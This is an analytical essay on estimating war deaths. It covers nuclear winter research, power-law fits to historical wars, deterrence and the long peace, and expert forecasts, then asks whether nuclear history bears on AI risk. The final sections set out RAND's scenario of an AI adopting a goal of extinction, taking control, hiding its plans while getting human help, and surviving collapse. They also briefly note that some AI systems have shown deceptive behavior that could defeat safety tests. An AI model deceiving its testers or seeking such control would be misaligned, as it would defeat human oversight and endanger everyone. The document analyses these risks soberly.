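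The National Academies committee traced each step from explosion to famine and concluded that uncertainty builds up from one step to the next. It found the greatest uncertainty in fires and their emissions and in how people would respond. For example, fuel in cities is poorly mapped, and nobody knows how rubble would burn or how much soot rain would remove. The committee also criticized earlier studies for assuming that countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. But halving the number of weapons need not halve the harm, because once smoke is thick enough, adding more blocks little extra sunlight.

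*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) presents scientists as divided on the question. The National Academies report did not resolve the disagreement, and recommended that several research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. This is sensible advice for estimating what a typical nuclear war would do, but researchers have to study the extreme cases to find out how bad one could be.

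The United Nations has begun its own assessment, its first major study of the subject since 1988. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists in December 2024 and expects a report in 2027. Unlike the American committee, the panel will cover radiation. It first met in September 2025 and had further sessions scheduled in Geneva for September 2026. *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (The Nation, Thailand, 2025) reports that at the first meeting one of the deputy chairs, the Nagasaki survivor and physician Masao Tomonaga, hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", a stronger claim than any simulation described here supports.

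Published estimates range from no deaths to the entire population of the Earth, according to the announcement of a lecture Toon is due to give at Stanford, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). The announcement suggests that explosions over populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout, and that environmental damage and social collapse could kill about ten times as many as the explosions.

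### A billion battle deaths

Statisticians can estimate the risk of an enormous war without any of this physics, by extending the curve that fits past wars. In Clauset's data, 51 of 95 wars are in the tail and about 52 wars begin per century, so the expected number per century with at least a billion battle deaths is

52 × (51/95) × (1,000,000,000 / 7,061)^(−(α−1))

The table gives the result for his estimate of α and for values one standard error above and below it.

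| α | Chance that a tail war reaches a billion | Such wars per century | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46 | 1 in 230 | 0.12 | 830 years |
| 1.53 | 1 in 540 | 0.05 | 1,900 years |
| 1.60 | 1 in 1,200 | 0.02 | 4,400 years |

Clauset made a similar calculation. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* gives his median wait as 1,339 years, close to the figure of about 1,300 implied by the middle row. (With a constant yearly risk, the median wait is about 70 percent of the average.) The article also gives a 5 percent chance of such a war within 400 years. At the middle row's rate, the chance would reach 5 percent in about 100 years, so the 400-year figure probably reflects uncertainty about the average wait rather than how much actual waits vary.

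He told Nautilus that nobody should use these numbers as predictions. He wanted to see what would follow if the process behind wars never changed. If it had been the same throughout history, a war with a billion deaths should probably have happened by now. None has, so he infers that the process must have changed more than 200 years ago. He is right, for the simple reason that fewer than a billion people were alive until about 1800.

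His warning should be taken seriously because a billion deaths is 60 times the size of the largest war on record, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. A lognormal curve that fits the same wars would lower the middle estimate from 0.05 to roughly 0.008 per century. A curve whose tail has an upper limit, as in Cirillo and Taleb's method, would change the estimate again.

Clauset's data are also unsuitable for estimating deaths in a nuclear war because they include only soldiers. The world's armed forces have fewer than 30 million members. A billion battle deaths would require states to conscript an eighth of humanity and lose every one of those soldiers. A nuclear war could kill a billion people and still add only a few million to the Correlates of War total. The number of soldiers among the dead in Hiroshima is usually estimated at about 20,000.

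None of the 95 wars was a nuclear exchange. One of them, the 1999 war between India and Pakistan, involved two nuclear powers, but neither used its nuclear weapons. The fit describes how conventional wars grew as armies fought on and more states joined. A nuclear war could kill most of its victims in a few hours, or through a famine that continues after the fighting ends, and the wars since 1823 provide almost no information about either process.

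Xia and colleagues describe how 4,400 explosions could lead to 5.3 billion deaths, but don't estimate the probability that anyone will launch those weapons. Clauset used a curve to estimate the probability of a billion deaths, without describing how they would happen. His figure of 0.05 per century can't be used as the chance of the war that Xia and colleagues simulated, because it refers to soldiers killed by any means in wars between states. Calculating an expected death toll would require separate estimates of the chances that a nuclear war would occur, that the attackers would target cities, and that enough soot would rise.

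### Extending the curve to extinction

Some researchers have extrapolated the curve to human extinction. Braumoeller calculated from his own fit that any given war has a 1 in 200 chance of being twice as deadly as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. Clauset's parameters, from the same list of wars, put the chance of 8 billion deaths at 3.3 in 10,000. If a new war begins every two years, Braumoeller's figures imply that by 2100 there is about an 18 percent chance of a war twice as deadly as the Second World War and about a 1.2 percent chance of one that kills everyone.

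Later writers who adopted his parameters, and gave some weight to the idea that war has become rarer, put the chance of extinction at just under 1 percent. They strongly doubted this number because small changes in the exponent alter it greatly, other curves fit the data as well, and a war would be unlikely to continue after killing 90 percent of the population. They also found it hard to imagine how the Second World War could have escalated until it killed every farmer in Australia. Still, they saw no technological reason to rule out extinction, given what nuclear and biological weapons might do.

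A more basic flaw in the calculation is that its curve has no upper limit on deaths. With α at 1.53, a war eight times as large is only about three times less likely. The curve therefore implies that one in three wars with a billion deaths would go on to kill 8 billion. This would require the last survivors to be hardly more difficult to reach than the first victims. Almost all of the probability the curve assigns to extinction also comes from wars that kill more people than exist, so the estimate is mostly a result of the missing limit.

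Forecasters who consider nuclear war directly distinguish much more sharply between mass death and extinction. On the prediction site Metaculus, a small group once gave a 45 percent chance of more than 4 billion deaths if at least 1,000 nuclear weapons exploded. The forecast for a similar question about extinction was only 2 percent. The first number looks high, given the dispute over soot, but the gap between the two is easier to defend. Even in Xia and colleagues' largest scenario, there is enough food for about 1.4 billion people. Australia's wheat harvest holds up or falls only slightly, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries. For everyone to die, the cold would have to be much worse than Xia and colleagues calculated, or something else, such as disease or the collapse of farming in the least affected countries, would have to kill the famine's survivors.

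## Nuclear deterrence and the record since 1945

No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as either world war, although several states have had weapons that could make a war far deadlier than either. A common explanation is that nuclear weapons made the wars that occurred less severe, because nuclear powers avoided fighting each other at full strength, but also raised the possible death toll of a war between those powers to hundreds of millions or more.

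Estimates of deaths in an all-out nuclear war leave little doubt that nuclear weapons raised the number of people a war could kill. Their deterrent effect is much harder to test, because testing it means comparing the wars since 1945 with those that would have happened if nobody had built the bomb.

### How deterrence could make wars smaller

A state deters an attack by convincing a rival that the damage from retaliation would outweigh any gain from the attack. A state that would lose a conventional war can still do this with nuclear weapons if enough of them would survive a surprise attack. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after such an attack a second-strike capability. When both sides have one, neither can expect to win by striking first.

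Suppose a state values a disputed province at 100 and a nuclear war at −10,000. A full invasion has a 60 percent chance of taking the province and a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, so its expected value is 60 − 200, or −140. A limited raid has a 20 percent chance of taking the province and a 0.1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, so its expected value is 20 − 10, or +10. The state therefore prefers the raid, though it would prefer the invasion if neither side had nuclear weapons.

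The raid illustrates the stability–instability paradox. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021) traces the idea to Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist who argued in the 1960s that a stable nuclear balance makes smaller wars more likely. If both sides are confident that a border war will stay limited, they have less reason to avoid one. Getting the bomb may also make a weaker state bolder, because a stronger neighbor that could once have answered a raid with an invasion now has to worry about nuclear retaliation.

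*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a formal model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when one state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, because any fighting could set off a nuclear attack. Since much of the restraint in this model comes from the danger of nuclear war, reducing that danger could make conventional war more likely.

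If the paradox holds, nuclear weapons should change the shape of the distribution of war deaths, with more small wars, fewer large ones, and a small chance of a war larger than any before.

### Rival explanations for the long peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the term "Long Peace" in 1986. As Spagat and colleagues point out, he knew about the many smaller wars since 1945. He was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had not fought each other, despite provocations that might have led to all-out war in earlier times. He gave nuclear weapons part of the credit. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further and argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful.

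China is one example that supports Waltz's view, according to the political science site Good Authority. Both superpowers considered attacking China to stop it from getting the bomb, yet its foreign policy arguably became less aggressive once it had one. The example is debatable, since China fought Soviet troops on their border in 1969, five years after its first nuclear test, and invaded Vietnam in 1979.

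The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to preventing another world war. He thought the memory of the Second World War was frightening enough to deter a third, and that both superpowers were fairly content with what they had won. But the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller replied that Hitler was largely responsible for that war. If so, Mueller's theory offers little reassurance against another leader who wants war.

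The Korean War may also have taught leaders restraint. North Korea failed to conquer the South, and American-led forces then failed to conquer the North. Spagat and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that American planners had hardly considered limited war before Korea. A change in war sizes around 1950 would fit the timing of the Korean War better than that of Hiroshima. But deterrence may still have contributed, because leaders had a strong reason to keep wars limited once both superpowers had the bomb.

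Other researchers credit trade and political institutions. *The Kantian Peace*, a 1999 study by John Oneal and Bruce Russett, found that democracy, trade and shared membership in international organizations all reduced militarized disputes between 1885 and 1992, including before the nuclear age. The evidence for trade is weaker than for democracy. The link between trade and the outbreak of conflict disappeared when other researchers reanalyzed an earlier version of the study and accounted for the tendency of peace to last from one year to the next.

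In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Braumoeller argued that "international orders", such as the Western alliance or the Soviet bloc, explain differences in conflict better than human progress does. He admitted there was little theory about how they work. The American promise to defend its allies with nuclear weapons held the Western order together, so the order's effects are hard to separate from those of deterrence.

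Historians also disagree about whether the long peace was unusual enough to need a special explanation. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, quote Levy's calculation, based on five centuries of experience, that the great powers had a 0.5 percent chance of going 44 years without fighting each other. That calculation assumes the early rate of war still applied, although great-power wars had become much rarer long before 1945. At the nineteenth-century rate of five such wars per century, the chance is about 11 percent. Levy's calculation also assumes that the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, doesn't count as a great-power war.

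Siverson and Ward looked at pairs of major powers instead and concluded that a 42-year peace had a probability of about one-third. They also note that the United States and Russia had never fought a war before the nuclear age. Their estimate is too high because it applies to a single pair, while the long peace required several pairs to avoid war at once, and because the data include the long peace itself.

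### Statistical studies of nuclear pairs

The history of the great powers since 1945 is a single case, so several researchers have compared pairs of states instead. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) sorted pairs by whether neither, one or both states had nuclear weapons and compared how often they fought. When both had them, war was much less likely but low-level disputes were more likely, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. When only one had them, both disputes and wars were more likely.

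Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalyzed Rauchhaus's data. His model implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars, which they attributed to a computational error. Numbers like this usually arise when one group in the data has no wars, because the best-fitting probability is then zero and the software stops at an arbitrarily small number.

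Bell and Miller used a more suitable method and took account of how often each pair of states had fought before getting nuclear weapons. They found that pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and no more or less likely to have low-level conflicts. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict. In a 2013 article about the study, they suggested that states that have recently acquired nuclear weapons expand their interests and get into disputes with new opponents.

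Bailo and Goldsmith's sample is too small for their result to show that nuclear weapons have no effect on war. It includes only 44 pairs of nuclear-armed countries, observed for a combined 1,115 years between 1954 and 2010. Only one pair, India and Pakistan in 1999, clearly fought a war with 1,000 battle deaths.

Whether one war is surprisingly few depends on the comparison. Siverson and Ward count seven pairs of major powers that went to war from 1816 to 1913, in 1,476 pair-years. At that rate, the nuclear pairs would have had about five wars, and the chance of one or none would be about 3 percent. But an average pair of states might fight once in several thousand years, and at that rate even one war would be more than expected. Neither comparison is good, because many nuclear pairs, such as Britain and France, are allies, and most non-nuclear pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing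 to fight about.

A few rivalries also account for most of the conflict in the nuclear group. By Bailo and Goldsmith's measure, five of the 44 pairs account for about 85 percent of it, and India and Pakistan alone for about a quarter. More than half of the pairs had none. A statistical test that includes all 44 therefore mostly compares a few rivalries with the other pairs.

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to solve this problem by studying three rivalries separately, those between India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each, they built an artificial pair from a weighted mix of other pairs with a similar history of conflict. They checked whether the real pair fought more than the artificial one after both sides had nuclear weapons, and only India and Pakistan did. This result is uncertain because an insurgency in Kashmir began at about the time Pakistan acquired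 nuclear weapons. The highest category of deaths in their data is 1,000 or more for each country, so the method also can't show whether nuclear weapons prevented wars with millions of deaths.

*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalyzed Bell and Miller's data and found little support for the idea that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive, but good evidence that other states target nuclear states less often. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, had similarly found that opponents of nuclear states hold back from violence in crises, though nuclear states face crises about as often as other states do. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts to the data and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly, which may explain why studies of direct fighting have had mixed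 results.

### Ukraine and the India–Pakistan fighting of 2025

The war in Ukraine supports both sides of the argument over whether nuclear weapons limit war. NATO countries have armed Ukraine but have not sent troops to fight Russia, and Russia has not bombed the supply depots in Poland. Fear of nuclear war is a plausible reason for both decisions. Yet the war has become one of the larger interstate wars of the past two centuries, so deterrence between nuclear powers doesn't keep their other wars small. Russia's nuclear weapons also did not stop Ukraine from invading Russia's Kursk region in 2024 or attacking Russian nuclear-capable bombers in 2025.

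In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India attacked targets in Pakistan. The two countries exchanged missile, drone and air strikes for four days, and India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan. The two governments' counts of their own dead total fewer than 100. The usual estimates of battle deaths in their earlier wars are about 7,000 in 1965, 11,000 in 1971 and 1,000 in 1999. Deterrence theory would predict this decline, and the stability-instability paradox would predict the repeated fighting.

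But outsiders can rarely establish why a government held back. In 1999, for example, India didn't send troops across the line that divides Kashmir. Bailo and Goldsmith describe one scholar who cited India's army chief and attributed this to concern for world opinion, and another who dismissed that explanation and credited Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The same uncertainty applies to 2025, when American diplomacy and both governments' limited aims may also have helped end the fighting.

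### How close were the near misses?

Luck may also explain much of the peaceful record. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped small warning charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer on board said that the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and that others, including the senior officer Vasili Arkhipov, then calmed him down. Other crew members doubted this account, and historians still disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

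In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Even if he had reported an attack, his superiors would probably have waited for radar confirmation before launching. Two months later, a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that Soviet leaders might really have feared an attack, but some historians who have studied Soviet-bloc archives think the war scare was greatly exaggerated.

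These cases matter because they bear on the rate of nuclear war:

wars per year = close calls per year × chance that a close call leads to war

Suppose there have been ten close calls in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If each had a 1 percent chance of leading to war, the yearly risk was about 0.13 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it was about 1.3 percent. The chance of avoiding war in all ten is 90 percent in the first case and 35 percent in the second, so the fact that war was avoided is only weak evidence about which estimate is right.

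### A million expected deaths a year

A low yearly risk can still outweigh all the wars on record. If there is one chance in a thousand each year of a war that kills a billion people, then

expected deaths per year = 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

Uppsala's researchers counted about 129,000 battle-related deaths worldwide in 2024. The expected yearly toll from the hypothetical nuclear war is nearly eight times as high, yet there would be a 93 percent chance of seeing no such war in 77 years, which is what the record shows. By the usual 95 percent standard, 77 years without one rules out only yearly risks above about 3.8 percent.

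Deterrence saves lives on average only if it prevents more deaths than nuclear war would be expected to cause. If a war like the Second World War would occur once a century without nuclear weapons and kill 65 million people, such wars would cause an average of 650,000 deaths a year. If nuclear weapons prevent all of them but create a risk of a war that kills a billion people, they reduce expected deaths only if the yearly risk of that war is below about 1 in 1,500. Whether nuclear weapons have made war less deadly on average therefore depends on a probability that no one can determine from the historical record.

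### Asking experts for the probability

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The survey asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045.

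| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Approximate yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| US public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% |

Participants spent a median of nine hours on the survey's two rounds. But those who gave low probabilities often cited the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, so the survey is partly based on the same ambiguous record. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions that were settled fairly quickly, which may be little evidence of how well they predict rare events over two decades. And the median is the wrong average for calculating expected deaths, because it ignores how high the highest answers are. At least a quarter of the experts answered 18.5 percent or more, which puts their mean above 6 percent.

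Other forecasts differ even more. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London over the following month. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the highest estimate was 4 million times the lowest. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, another 2022 forecasting project, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35 percent, which its forecasters thought was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

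A 2022 forecasting tournament comes closest to the billion-death example. Williams and colleagues report that its 12 domain experts gave a median 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100, or about 0.11 percent a year. The 88 superforecasters gave 4 percent, or about 0.05 percent a year. Two years later, superforecasters gave about the same yearly risk for a war that killed just 10 million people, even though a war that kills 800 million must be rarer. The groups and dates differed, but the mismatch suggests that such estimates could easily be off by several times.

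A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, so the experts' forecasts in the tournament imply at least 880,000 expected deaths a year, and the superforecasters' imply at least 410,000. The hypothetical conventional wars that deterrence might have prevented would kill 650,000 people a year. On these minimum tolls, nuclear weapons increase expected deaths if the experts are right and reduce them if the superforecasters are right.

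## The nuclear precedent applied to AI

Some writers see the way nuclear weapons raised the ceiling as a lesson for transformative AI. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on AI governance, defines the term as AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The argument has three steps:

1. Before 1945, no record of war deaths contained anything on the scale that nuclear weapons later made possible.
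2. A new technology then raised the ceiling within years, without leaving a mark in the record.
3. A calm record therefore puts no limit on how many people transformative AI could kill.

In a related argument, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries need a strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, just as "nations once developed nuclear strategies to secure their survival". They recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power in 1933, shortly before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The United States bombed Hiroshima twelve years later.

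*How bad could a war get?* applies the idea directly to war deaths. It finds no "strong reason to think there's an upper bound" on deaths in a war with AI commanders or autonomous weapons. World population is an upper bound, however, and even if nobody knows of a limit below that, this is not evidence that AI has raised the maximum possible death toll.

### What the precedent establishes

The historical part of the argument is sound, although the ceiling on war deaths rose more gradually than the date 1945 suggests. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly as many people as the deadliest conventional raid on Tokyo. The United States had only a handful of nuclear bombs at the end of 1945, about 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. Anyone who knew the number and power of the weapons could have followed this rise, which a list of wars would not have shown.

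If wars so far would look the same whether or not the ceiling on war deaths had risen, a calm record is not evidence either way. Someone who gives a 5 percent chance that AI will raise the ceiling should still give 5 percent after reading every dataset on past wars.

Other technologies might provide a better estimate. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt notes that people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition. He concludes that the mere presence of technology can't justify an estimate far above the historical rate, though the historical rate can help clarify what is new about the present.

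In a narrower comparison of gunpowder, rapid-fire guns, poison gas, bombers and nuclear weapons, only nuclear weapons, one of the five, made it possible to kill billions of people. But these are some of the most famous weapons in history, and the fraction would be close to zero if the list included every new engine and alloy.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected such comparisons for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. These comparisons imply starting probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The highest is about 1,700 times the lowest, so the starting probability depends largely on which comparison is used.

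### How AI differs from a bomb

Physicists can calculate much of what a nuclear weapon does. Xia and colleagues could estimate soot from the number of explosions, then the effects on harvests and hunger, and their critics could dispute each step separately. No comparable formula converts the abilities of an AI system into deaths, because a score on a programming test does not correspond to a physical effect, such as a blast radius, from which deaths could be estimated. This is the most serious weakness of the analogy, since it was calculations rather than death records that showed nuclear weapons had raised the number of people a war could kill.

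The maximum death toll from AI could still be high, even though there is no model to estimate it. Even with good physics, early official estimates of nuclear deaths left out the climate effects of smoke.

AI also differs from nuclear bombs in that it could choose targets and make plans. An AI system that pursued its own goals could start a conflict that no government wanted. Past wars would be a poor guide to such a conflict, because many of them ended when one side surrendered or both agreed to stop. In this respect AI could be more dangerous than the nuclear analogy suggests, but only if someone builds such a system and it gains control of something lethal.

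AI is also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the core techniques of AI are well known. They think rival states can match the most advanced systems within months. Training those systems still takes large numbers of advanced chips, but this physical bottleneck doesn't stop people from copying a finished model.

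The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how many actors have access to a dangerous technology. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the combined risk would be about 0.9 percent a year. With 1,000 such actors, it would be about 63 percent. But AI also has civilian and defensive uses, so wider access helps defenders as well as attackers. A hospital, for example, can use AI to find weaknesses in its own network before an attacker does.

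Deterrence is harder to apply to AI because it requires an identifiable opponent with something to lose. A threat of retaliation may restrain a government, but it would do little against an anonymous group with a stolen model or against an AI system with copies in many countries.

### Deterrence between AI powers

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore aim their deterrence proposal at states. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might secretly interfere with model training, launch cyberattacks, or bomb data centers. A state that expected this response would have less reason to make such a bid. To make the arrangement more stable, rivals would communicate, monitor one another's projects, and build data centers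 away from populated areas.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* compares mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to mutual assured destruction (MAD), which it says brought stability after the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly. But MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to attack a rival that has not yet used force.

Preventive attacks on nuclear programs are a closer precedent. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States did not bomb the Soviet nuclear program in the 1940s, and neither superpower attacked China's in the 1960s. This history offers little support for the prediction that one nuclear power would bomb another's data centers.

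In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could monitor one another well enough for deterrence to work. Satellites can find data centers, but they can't detect a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. A state could therefore miss a rival's breakthrough or attack a harmless project.

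False alarms could be common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 5 percent chance of being close to superintelligence in a given year, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 80 percent of cases in which the rival was close and 10 percent of cases in which it was not. Only about 30 percent of alarms would then be correct. Arnold adds that waiting for better evidence could also be dangerous, because progress might be too fast.

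Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the American research institute RAND, criticize the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* and describe the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that sabotage would be self-defense. Their reply addresses the charge of aggression, but not whether sabotage would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the RAND critics argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

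*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence, but expects it to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. It warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security for data centers could then make a war between nuclear powers more likely, in which case AI would have raised the chance of a nuclear war but not the maximum number of people it could kill.

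*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging conflict by making the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, instead of threatening a rival's AI project. The idea is borrowed from the Cold War, and its logic resembles that of second-strike forces. The strategy depends less than MAIM on knowing exactly how far a rival has progressed.

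### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison for most purposes. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. People use AI more now, but their argument depends mainly on how long organizations take to change.

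Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption to make AI safer. Organizations would test a system on less critical tasks before giving it control of anything important. If a robot stole paperclips when asked to fetch some quickly, its owners would switch it off long before letting it run a factory. Some AI systems have shown deceptive behavior, which could defeat such tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem that developers can address with better monitoring and other AI systems.

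For accidents, they prefer to compare AI with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants. Nuclear power accidents mainly harmed the countries that used it, and public opposition slowed the industry's growth.

History also supports this view. Most new technologies did not make a larger war possible, and British planners predicted far more deaths from bombing than actually occurred. Someone who predicted disaster from every new invention would nearly always have been wrong.

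Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, so their argument about accidents does not cover the uses most relevant to war deaths. A weapon can also kill many people before it is widely adopted. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test, before any army had reorganized around the bomb. Slow adaptation can even raise losses, as it did for the French army in 1914.

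Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this objection in their 2026 essay, writing that an attacker can skip the slow process of organizational adoption. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI is unusually dangerous because some of its abilities surprise even its developers. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that AI could arrive gradually and still differ fundamentally from earlier technologies.

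Narayanan and Kapoor's case on deliberate attacks therefore depends on the balance between attackers and defenders. They cite early internet worms, which at first left defenders far behind. Companies recovered by improving software, paying people to report flaws, and using automated tools to find more. A biological attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skills that a chatbot can't easily supply, and governments can restrict or monitor some of these.

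These are good reasons to expect many AI harms to be manageable. But societies learned to control computer worms by suffering attacks and repairing the damage. They could not learn this way from an attack that killed most of the people who would have learned from it. The history of cybersecurity is therefore better evidence about common harms than about the worst possible ones.

### RAND's three routes to extinction

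Researchers can ask how AI might kill people and what each method would require, instead of relying on an analogy. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, for example, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how his team examined whether AI could use any of three threats to kill everyone.

| Threat | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with all 12,000 or so warheads | People are too numerous and dispersed |
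| Engineered pathogens | Plausibly, with several used together | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | Plausibly, with a few hundred million tons | Someone would have to produce them without detection |

Extinction is such a demanding standard that an attack can fail to meet it and still be far deadlier than any war on record. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover.

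The three threats also affect the distribution of deaths differently. An AI system that launched existing nuclear weapons could make the worst case more likely, but it would not raise the maximum death toll, because governments can already launch those weapons. Pathogens designed with AI could raise the maximum if they could kill more people than the largest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues simulated.

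Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to adopt that goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society collapsed. The team thought none of its scenarios could happen by accident, although developers might unintentionally build a system with all four capabilities.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI system that had taken control would not need exotic technology and would have no reason to hurry. It cites past genocides as evidence that whoever controls a population can easily kill it. The deaths of Soviet prisoners in German captivity support this point. But the Observatory assumes that the AI system already has control, which is one of the four requirements on Vermeer's list. The disagreement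 is largely about how likely an AI system is to gain it.

### Using records and scenarios together

The casualty record is still the best starting point for forecasting familiar harms. A war that two states fight with AI-guided drones is still an interstate war. At Clauset's pre-1940 rate, the chance of at least one new large interstate war in a decade is about 80 percent, and at the later rate it is about 54 percent. A forecaster can adjust these numbers for any specific reason to think AI will make war more or less likely.

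For the ceiling, forecasters need scenarios with a stated probability for each step. Vermeer's four requirements provide an example:

chance of extinction = goal × control × concealment and human help × survival without humans

Each factor after the first is the probability of that step if the earlier ones have occurred. If all four factors are 10 percent, the probability of extinction is 1 in 10,000, and with 8 billion people at risk, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths. If all four are 50 percent, the probability is 1 in 16 and the expected toll is 500 million. A fuller estimate would also include scenarios that kill millions or billions without causing extinction.

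Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a well-founded probability needs either a set of similar past events or a precise model, and that AI risk has neither. They treat nuclear war as less speculative because nobody doubts that the risk is above zero. But no two nuclear-armed opponents have ever fought a nuclear war, and expert forecasts of one also vary widely. Governments have to plan for nuclear war anyway, so the lack of a reliable probability is not enough reason to ignore a possible catastrophe.

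The objection is still a good reason not to base policy on the final number alone. The individual steps are more useful, because halving the probability of one step halves the total risk, whether that risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 16. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, and Vermeer recommends better surveillance for pandemics and restrictions on powerful greenhouse gases. These precautions would also reduce the danger from human attackers, so governments can adopt them without first settling the probability of an AI catastrophe.
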